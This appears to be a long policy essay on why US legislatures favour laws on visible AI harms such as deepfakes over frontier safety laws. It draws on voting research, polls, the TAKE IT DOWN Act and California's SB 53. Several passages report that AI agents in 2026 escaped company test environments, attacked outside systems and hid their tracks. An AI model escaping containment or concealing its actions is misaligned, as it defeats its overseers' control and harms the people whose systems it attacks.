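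This evidence concerns presidents and public spending. The study's preliminary check on Senate elections also found an effect of preparedness near zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive. A law such as SB 53 also differs from the policies studied because it regulates companies without spending much. The study therefore supports a general claim about prevention and credit more strongly than any particular claim about state legislators and AI.

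### Indifferent voters or uninformed ones

Researchers have more often confirmed that voters reward disaster relief than that they fail to reward preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that several studies of the electoral payoff from relief did not measure prevention spending. They also object to the inference that voters do not value prevention, since election returns would look the same if voters had never heard of the spending.

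They therefore asked 2,932 American adults directly in a 2021 survey. When respondents had to choose, 69% put prevention first and 20% put relief first. Respondents then judged a hypothetical governor seeking re-election who had either raised disaster spending, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. A smaller survey in 2023, after public attention to the Covid-19 pandemic had faded, again found a strong preference for prevention.

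Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums. They found eleven from general elections between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had sent to voters and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all general-election referendums sent by legislatures. The comparison is fragile because there are so few cases, and one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Still, it suggests that voters are no more hostile to prevention than to other things legislatures ask them to approve.

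The survey's sample was not random, and respondents may describe themselves as more prudent than they are when they vote. More importantly, the experiment told every respondent what the governor had done, whereas few voters in real elections know how much their governor spent on flood planning. The two studies are therefore compatible, since voters may like prevention when they are told about it, while incumbents get no reward because voters rarely are. In that case the problem lies in the chain that Arnold described, and better publicity could repair some of it.

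Politicians may also misread their constituents. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators believed constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who misread voters on AI in the same way would hold back a frontier AI bill even if it were popular and its sponsor thought the risk was serious.

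Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, proposed that voters don't reward preparedness because they expect it to fail more often than relief, even though they value the two equally when they work. Hartmann designed an experiment in rural Malawi to test this idea. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, caution against treating voters' reactions to disasters as evidence of irrationality. A government's response to a flood can reveal how competent it is, so rational voters may change their minds about the government afterward even though it didn't cause the flood.

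### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Voters who understand the value of prevention could still decline to reward it if they distrusted the politicians spending the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of elections in which voters do not know politicians' motives. The voters in the model are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

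An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a hundred towns each need a levee that would cost $10 million and prevent $15 million of damage, and every voter knows this. Eighty of the mayors are honest, and twenty are crooked and could skim money from the building contract. Voters can see whether a mayor builds a levee but not why.

Ten of the crooked mayors find the money tempting enough to build a levee, while only four of the honest mayors build one. Ten of the fourteen mayors who build are therefore crooks, so a voter who sees a levee puts the chance that this mayor is a crook at about 71%. A challenger drawn from the same population has a 20% chance of being one. The town will keep its levee whoever wins, so the voter chooses the challenger.

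Of the 86 mayors who built nothing, ten are crooked, or about 12%. Mayors who built nothing therefore look safer than a challenger and win re-election. The 76 honest mayors did not build because they foresaw this. As a result, 86 towns go without a levee that their voters know would have left each town $5 million better off.

The trap depends on the opportunity to steal. If strict auditing made skimming impossible, building a levee would no longer cast suspicion on a mayor, and honest mayors could go ahead. An experiment in Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), *Who Do You Trust?*, fits this reasoning. Leaders who alone knew the true cost of averting a simulated disaster reported a cost to the other players, who then contributed money. When the leaders stood to gain by exaggerating, the other players trusted them less and contributed less, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster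 Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*.

Frontier safety laws give legislators little to steal. The nearest equivalent to suspecting theft would be suspecting that legislators who support these laws are helping large AI developers burden their smaller rivals. A voter who cannot judge the technical case might reasonably act on that suspicion. Applying Gailmard and Patty's argument to AI is conjecture, since they were writing about natural disasters and climate change.

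### What organised opposition does to a bill

A legislator also weighs the trouble a bill will cause. *Behavioral Public Choice* (Viscusi and Gayer, 2015) describes a standard result in the economics of politics: a few people with a lot at stake can outweigh many people with a little at stake each, even when the many would lose more in total. Viscusi and Gayer had in mind policies that benefit the few, but the same imbalance can block a policy that burdens them.

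A safety rule might cost each of five developers $20 million and be worth $10 to each of 40 million residents. The residents would gain $400 million in total and the developers would lose $100 million. Each developer could sensibly spend a few million dollars on lobbyists, lawyers and campaign donations to stop the rule, but few residents would give up an afternoon for $10. The developers also have technical knowledge that legislators' staff lack, and they can warn that jobs will move to another state.

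The legislative process magnifies this advantage because opponents can kill a bill by defeating it at any one stage. A bill that costs money typically has to clear seven stages, counting committees, floor votes and the governor. With a 95% chance at each stage, it becomes law about 70% of the time. If opponents cut the chance at each stage to 75%, the figure falls to about 13%. These percentages are only a guide, because real stages are not independent.

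### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Legislators can easily win credit for laws against sexual deepfakes, and they face weak opposition. MultiState calls these laws "an easy target for state lawmakers", and in 2025 states passed deepfake bills at three to four times the rate of other AI bills. Sponsors can name the people the law will help. The people who make the images have no trade association, and few legislators would want their support.

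The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act had the same advantages. Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota sponsored it in the Senate, and Republican María Elvira Salazar of Florida and Democrat Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania led the House version. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April.

Two teenagers became the public faces of the bill. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into fake nudes and circulated them on Snapchat, and Francesca Mani of New Jersey had a similar experience at her school. Cruz has said that Berry's family tried for months to have the images removed, and that Snapchat took them down only after his office intervened. The episode meets all the conditions in Arnold's account, because the family could see that the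 images were gone, knew what had led to their removal, and knew which senator's office was responsible. The Act offered other victims the same result without a senator's help. Melania Trump also campaigned for it, which gave the White House a share of the credit.

Technology companies that often resist regulation, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and X, supported the bill. It required little of them. The large platforms already banned such images under their own rules, and the Act gave them a year to set up a process for removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request. It also protects a platform from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith, so a company unsure about a request can delete the image at almost no risk to itself.

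That risk falls on people whose lawful posts are removed, who could not have known in advance that they would be affected. Civil-liberties groups spoke for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the 48-hour limit would push platforms towards automatic filters and hasty deletion. They also objected that the Act did not penalise people who file false requests or give users a way to contest a removal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the new crime but opposed the removal provisions as open to misuse. Critics also quoted President Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was.

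Supporters replied that the Act covers only intimate images shared without consent. A valid request must come from the person shown or someone acting for them, be signed, identify the image, and state in good faith that the person did not consent. Those conditions limit honest mistakes more than deliberate abuse, because, as critics noted, the Act has no penalty for false requests. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican and one of the two House members who voted no, called the bill ripe for abuse. The objections had little electoral force, since a member who voted no would have had to explain the vote to victims' families.

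A bill that earns credit and costs little can still pass slowly. The Senate approved an earlier version of this one by unanimous consent in December 2024, and negotiators included it in a year-end spending package, but the package collapsed and the bill expired when that Congress ended. The victims were as vivid and the costs as low in 2024 as in 2025. The bill ran out of time on the legislative calendar, which neither the vividness of its victims nor the incentives of its supporters does much to explain.

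### Information, cost and credit

The TAKE IT DOWN Act had low costs and victims who were easy to picture, so it fits two explanations: that legislators follow electoral incentives, and that they misperceive risks because vivid cases come to mind most easily. The explanations differ on what would produce more frontier safety laws. If legislators and voters underrate dangers they cannot picture, then credible forecasts or demonstrations of what a model can do should lead to more of these laws. If legislators already accept the danger and are responding to incentives, the same information would have little effect, and bills that cost less or gave their sponsors something to show voters would have much more.

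California's two attempts at a frontier law fit the second prediction, though they are only one case. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he already agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which required less of companies, so the outcome could change without a change in his stated view of the danger. But AI systems had advanced in the meantime, and SB 53 also addressed some of his objections to the design of SB 1047.

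The way a law is written could give its sponsors clearer credit. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security after the September 11 attacks as prevention that governments did fund generously, because travellers see it whenever they fly. Illinois's requirement for independent audits of frontier developers could give its sponsors a regular result to point to. SB 53 gives its sponsors less to point to because its incident reports are confidential.

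The failure of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination, a harm that people already suffer, fits the view that legislators follow incentives better than the view that they misperceive risks. Companion-chatbot laws are harder to explain this way, because they put real duties on companies and still passed in both Republican and Democratic states. The credit for protecting children may have outweighed the cost, but testing the theory requires estimating both before the vote. If any law that passes counts as proof that its credit exceeded its cost, no evidence could refute the theory.

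California's levees are evidence against this view. Experts warned in January 2005 that the Central Valley's flood defences were a "ticking time bomb", but little happened until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control by 64% to 36%. In Los Angeles County, 67% of voters supported the measure, although most of the money would go elsewhere. Katrina had made the danger easier to imagine, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, although the levees were no weaker than before and repairs were no cheaper.

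They add that such attention fades, citing surveys in which 30% of New Orleans residents put levee repair among their top two priorities in late 2006 and 2% called hurricane protection their top concern by mid-2008. The true decline was probably smaller than the drop from 30% to 2%, because more people will list an issue in their top two than name it as their top concern. The city had also repaired some of its defences by mid-2008.

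A disaster such as Katrina changes both beliefs and incentives, because it makes people more afraid and makes politicians who act more visible. A serious AI accident would do the same, so a wave of frontier laws after one would not show whether misperception or incentives had been holding legislators back. Private briefings would be a cleaner test. If legislators who received detailed evidence about catastrophic risk, without public attention, then introduced more frontier bills than colleagues who did not, misperception would have been part of the problem. If the briefings changed their beliefs but not the bills they introduced, incentives would be the better explanation.

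## The view that present harms rightly come first

Some people think legislatures are right to pass more laws on visible AI harms than on catastrophic risks, because people already being hurt have the stronger claim on a legislature's time. On this view, even a legislator who judged every risk accurately and did not care about re-election might pass mostly laws on deepfakes and chatbots. Some people who hold this view distrust the AI industry, while others are hopeful about the technology and wary of governments.

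### Harms that courts already understand

Much of this debate began in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. A month later the journal *Nature* published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which called stories about existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple civilisation, "fearmongering" and "not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to attack it.

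Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the same case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in 2024. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They contrast these harms with "imaginary scenarios" that they accuse company laboratories of promoting. According to KPFA's *Hyping AI*, their 2025 book *The AI Con* rejects both the industry's promises of rising convenience and its warnings of a robot apocalypse.

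The strongest part of the argument is about what lawmakers can know. A prosecutor who brings a case under SB 926 has a victim, an image and a suspect, and the offence extends one that California courts already apply. If the law is too narrow, a failed case will reveal the gap and legislators can amend the law. SB 53's drafters could not expect such feedback, because no failed prosecution will show whether they set its computing-power threshold correctly.

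*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. They did not, which suggests they thought the danger was further off. But a company that stops alone may only fall behind its rivals, so its decision to continue is weak evidence of what its executives believe. A danger some years away can also be urgent for a legislature if laws to address it take years to write and enforce.

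Even if present harms should come first, legislatures may not have passed the right laws on them. Discrimination is prominent on Hanna and Bender's list, but the comprehensive state bills against it failed while deepfake bills passed easily. A legislature following Hanna and Bender would have focused far more on employers, landlords, insurers and police forces.

### The cost of acting too early

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more hopeful about AI. They compare it with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They accept that people will misuse AI, but object to the downsides of some of the remedies in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

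They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their examples come from earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting bomb-making information on the internet. Federal officials also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the export controls, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

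A comparison with nuclear weapons is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Nonproliferation was very expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, so limits on release would delay the spread of capable models only briefly unless governments kept tightening them. Governments would eventually have to license models and restrict open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

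They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For cyberattacks, that means helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses before criminals do, and paying outsiders who report flaws. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

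SB 53 is mild by this standard. It acts before harm occurs and burdens developers, but the legislature passed it in the ordinary way, and it does not stop any company from releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also name transparency rules and audits as measures that they and people more fearful of AI both support. Their argument therefore counts heavily against SB 1047, which would have barred some releases, but does little to justify states having passed so few laws like SB 53.

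Like flood preparedness, resilience also wins few votes, because voters rarely notice an attack that a hospital repelled. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience. They blame the number of bodies that must cooperate and the veto points that have built up in American government.

### Whether fear of catastrophe is an availability cascade

A stronger charge is that vivid stories have led people to overrate catastrophe. An availability cascade is the self-reinforcing spread of a belief about a risk, as repetition makes the belief seem more plausible and discourages dissent. Popular culture had made people receptive to such a cascade about AI long before 2023. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives rely on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* more than on facts. Freethink's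 *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* notes that stringent AI bills followed shortly after *TIME*'s "The End of Humanity" cover of June 2023.

The best evidence for a cascade comes from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and warned that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. Since the argument had hardly changed, something else must explain most of the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made readers more receptive.

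But the evidence had changed too, because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment that summer. Lichtenberg also points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. A belief that spread by repetition may therefore still be true. The same holds for sexual deepfakes. The fake pictures of Taylor Swift made the issue vivid, but there were real victims in schools. Both habits of mind may also operate at once. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on each side, records the claims that fiction conditions people to fear AI and that the absence of any past catastrophe makes them complacent.

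Any cascade among legislators in 2023 had produced very little law by the end of 2025, when only two states had adopted frontier safety laws, but it may have influenced them in other ways. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that money and attention are finite, and that talking about extinction demands far less of AI companies than fixing bias, surveillance or job losses. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Kayser-Bril makes a similar charge, contrasting AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. He argues that AI companies exaggerate future harm to make present harm look small and to make themselves seem the only ones competent to manage the technology.

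Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test this reasoning step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise, and they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the concern. They also note that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. Still, the record in California supports them on one point. Companies may lose nothing by issuing warnings, but business associations opposed SB 53 once legislators tried to turn the warnings into duties.

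Marc Andreessen is the most prominent investor to have praised the theory of cascades. In *Availability Cascades* he calls it the most important idea he has come across in twenty years and explains how "availability entrepreneurs" start cascades to advance their own agendas. He never mentions AI in the essay, and he warns readers that they cannot judge a topic's importance by whether a cascade has formed around it. He attacked fears about AI in a long manifesto in June 2023, using a different term, "moral panic", as Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*. In the passage closest to the theory, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he accuses people who demand AI laws of feeding the panic while posing as "selfless champions of the public good". Andreessen has an interest of his own, as co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz,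 a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies.

### When smaller harms add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has questioned whether legislators need to choose between present and existential dangers. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, ends or cripples civilisation. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms build on one another and weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

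Suppose fabricated recordings have taught voters to disbelieve genuine ones, criminals have used AI to steal many people's savings, and hospitals have lost patients' trust after repeated break-ins. Then a pandemic begins. Officials issue accurate warnings, but too few people believe them for public health measures to work. No AI system planned this, and no single incident leading to it would have looked existential.

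If this picture is right, some laws on present harms also reduce catastrophic risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. But the benefit depends on the law. Rules on election recordings, fraud and weak security protect institutions that everyone depends on. A law that punishes an adult for faking a sexual image of a neighbour protects the victim, which is reason enough to pass it, but it does much less to help a society govern itself in a crisis. Even sound institutions might not stop a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen.

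### A low bar for grave risks

Price agrees that present harms matter, but rejects the idea that dealing with disputed forecasts can wait. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make a seal fail, but managers overruled them. Managers at NASA had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

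Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in ten million flights, as a crude ceiling on acceptable risk for a danger to everyone alive. A one-in-ten-million risk of killing eight billion people still amounts to an average loss of 800 lives. He adds that some of the field's leading scientists are giving the warnings, so *Nature*'s editors needed far stronger grounds than they had for dismissing them. Anyone who dismisses a grave warning must show that it is extremely unlikely to be right.

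One objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities experts attach to AI disaster are far from tiny. His rule also governs what deserves attention, not what deserves a law. Narayanan and Kapoor set a high bar for restricting people's liberty. A legislator can accept both standards by first requiring companies to test, publish and report, and considering bans only later.

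Another reason not to wait is that some outcomes are irreversible. A legislature that acts late on deepfakes fails the people already harmed, but it can protect the next victims. Legislators can also repeal a bad law, as the retreat from encryption controls showed. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. But irreversibility favours frontier laws mainly to the extent that they reduce the chance of the very worst outcomes, because a society could recover from most incidents grave enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53 and then tighten its rules. Some losses from visible harms are also permanent for the people who suffer them.

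Sceptics answer that predictions of doom have a poor record. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites fears about overpopulation and peak oil that came to nothing, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years without AI systems that improve themselves or scheme against their makers should lower estimates of the danger. That record is informative only if earlier systems could have behaved in these ways. For most of that time they could barely hold a conversation, so both optimists and pessimists would have expected the same record. The argument also has little bearing on misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which an AI system built to design medicines generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, though making any of them would still have taken materials, equipment and skill.

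### The probability that reverses the ranking

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose a legislature has time for one more law. A law on a visible harm would prevent 100 deaths over ten years. A frontier safety law would reduce by a tenth the chance of an AI disaster that kills ten million people. If that chance is *p* over the same ten years, the frontier law saves an average of *p* × 0.1 × 10,000,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 lives. It therefore saves more lives on average than the other law if *p* is greater than 1 in 10,000.

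| Chance of the disaster in ten years | Average lives saved by the frontier law | Lives saved by the visible-harm law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |

The frontier law ranks higher once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Either estimate strongly favours the frontier law. Calo calls the risk "low", but even a chance of 1 in 1,000 favours the frontier law tenfold. A sceptic who is 99% sure that there is no danger, and gives 1% weight to a forecast of 10%, should still act as though the chance were about 1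 in 1,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the inputs, arguing in a 2024 essay (listed in *At a glance*) that estimates of AI existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. Price answers that officials must often use imprecise, contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. Both points have force. A legislator who cannot tell whether the risk is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000 can use the table to see how much the difference matters, but will learn little else from it.

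The frontier law's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of disaster. If the law reduced that probability by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 100. Even SB 53's supporters called its requirements minimal, which is a reason to suspect a small effect. Someone could therefore be very worried about AI and still put the visible-harm law first. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the humiliation and distress that deepfake laws mostly address.

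### What the evidence of 2026 changed

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views after a summer in which AI agents broke out of company tests and attacked outside systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They now think that agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that the evidence warrants urgent action.

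Those concessions, from critics with no reason to exaggerate, weaken the claim that catastrophic risks are purely hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed that anyone could separate out a class of "speculative" risks and give it lower priority. The summer's events illustrate the difficulty, since an agent escaping its developer's control was still a forecast in 2023 but had been reported as an incident by 2026.

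The same incidents also support part of the original case. The harm was relatively small, the agents hid their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely, so society had a warning well short of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as support for their view that AI dangers grow gradually enough for people to respond. Security practitioners mostly blame ordinary negligence by the companies, whereas many AI safety researchers see agents that will become harder to control as they improve. The incidents do not show which group is right, whether attackers or defenders will gain more from better AI, or how likely anyone is to build a working biological weapon with a model's help.

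Narayanan (2026) had already made his framework conditional in July. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he holds that it is correct unless and until there is a sharp break, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Anyone who uses his argument to rank present harms first is relying on that break not coming before the law can respond.

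## Whether voters discount catastrophic AI risk

Two explanations for the shortage of frontier safety laws imply different attitudes among voters. If vivid cases distort judgement, voters should doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they have never seen one. If legislators seek credit, voters may believe in the danger but not reward anyone for reducing it. Polls can help distinguish these explanations only if they measure separately whether people believe the risk is real, want a law against it, and base their votes on it. In 2026 most Americans worried about AI and wanted more regulation, and a sizeable minority thought AI might end humanity, but almost nobody named it as the country's most important problem.

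### Believing that the danger is real

In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier, 50% were more concerned, a difference that sampling error could explain. The question measures only people's general mood about AI in daily life.

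Fewer adults saw a high risk of human extinction from AI (33%) than of any other danger in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction was rated a high risk by 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

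Loss of control worries more people than extinction does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans in a September poll with YouGov worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A 2023 YouGov poll, described in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), found that far more people agree that AI *could* do great harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the YouGov poll also tested the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

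| What respondents agreed with | Poll | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 1,001 voters, July 2023 | 86% | Axios |
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | same poll | about 75% | Axios |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | same poll | 70% | Kestin and Soares |
| There is a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction | US adults, October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
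| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% | The Argument |

People can agree that something "could" happen because they cannot rule it out, but to call it "likely" or a "high risk" they have to judge its probability. The passing of time is a poor explanation for the lower figures in 2026, because opinion of AI has become more negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good.

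The three highest figures also come from a poll commissioned by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. A sponsor can choose questions that most people will agree with. The same poll found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development, and three years later 64% of adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. The institute's figures on catastrophe need more caution than its figure on speed, which the later, independent poll broadly matched with a different question.

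Kestin and Soares have a stake too. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he gave the talk they studied, at Harvard in March 2026. Among 89 attendees who answered identical questions before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates shifted most among people who had heard little about the subject, by about 12 percentage points. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, a shift of that size in about an hour suggests that newcomers' estimates change easily, so a poll may record a passing impression.

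### Wanting a law

Americans want more regulation by wide margins. In June and July 2026, 68% of adults thought government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the October ABC poll, about two-thirds said the federal government had done too little, as did 54% of Republicans. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

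None of these questions specifies what the regulation would do, so a respondent who wants prison for people who make sexual deepfakes and one who wants audits of frontier developers both count as wanting more. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes the closest thing to a comparison, the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. "Human control" is a vague phrase, but it is closer to catastrophic risk than to deepfakes, and respondents did not rank it below a danger to their own livelihoods.

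Gallup's 2025 research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in AI, also found majorities in favor of government regulation and of testing by independent experts. The project has less reason than a safety group to exaggerate support for rules, though it still has an interest in the answers.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted government were also more likely to support restrictions, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations at a single point in time, so they cannot show that raising someone's estimate of the danger would make that person want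 a law.

### Voting on it

Belief and support have so far had little effect on what voters call important. Gallup (2026) asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, answers in the category "advancement of computers/technology" made up less than 0.5% of the total, or fewer than six of 1,200 adults. The category reached 1% in April but stayed below that in every other month of the year through July. Poor leadership and government led with 28%, followed by immigration with 12% and the economy and the cost of living with 11% each.

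An open-ended question can understate concern about an issue. Some people who fear losing work to AI may have answered "unemployment", which drew 1%. Social Security drew no mentions in July, yet few politicians would conclude that they could safely cut pensions. An issue that ranks low is not on people's minds, but the ranking doesn't measure how they would react if a politician did something about it.

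The Argument, an opinion magazine that runs its own polls, asked voters for their top two issues, and only 6% included AI. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2% of all voters both thought this and listed AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The figures are rounded, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a leading issue.

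This is the strongest polling evidence that voters discount catastrophic risk, and it can be read in at least three ways. Some voters may have told the pollster that extinction was likely without believing it in a way that affects their choices. Others may believe it but think that no government can help. Still others may have the blind spot that the magazine's Lakshya Jain describes, in which a danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives. His poll offers some support for this third reading, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

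Visible effects seem to move opinion faster. Annenberg polled nearly the same people in spring and summer 2026. The share opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error.

In the November midterms, voters asked to choose their most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to early exit polls from CBS News (2026). This is compatible with the NBC exit poll, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on them, because voters asked about one issue at a time can say yes to all of them. In the CBS poll, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

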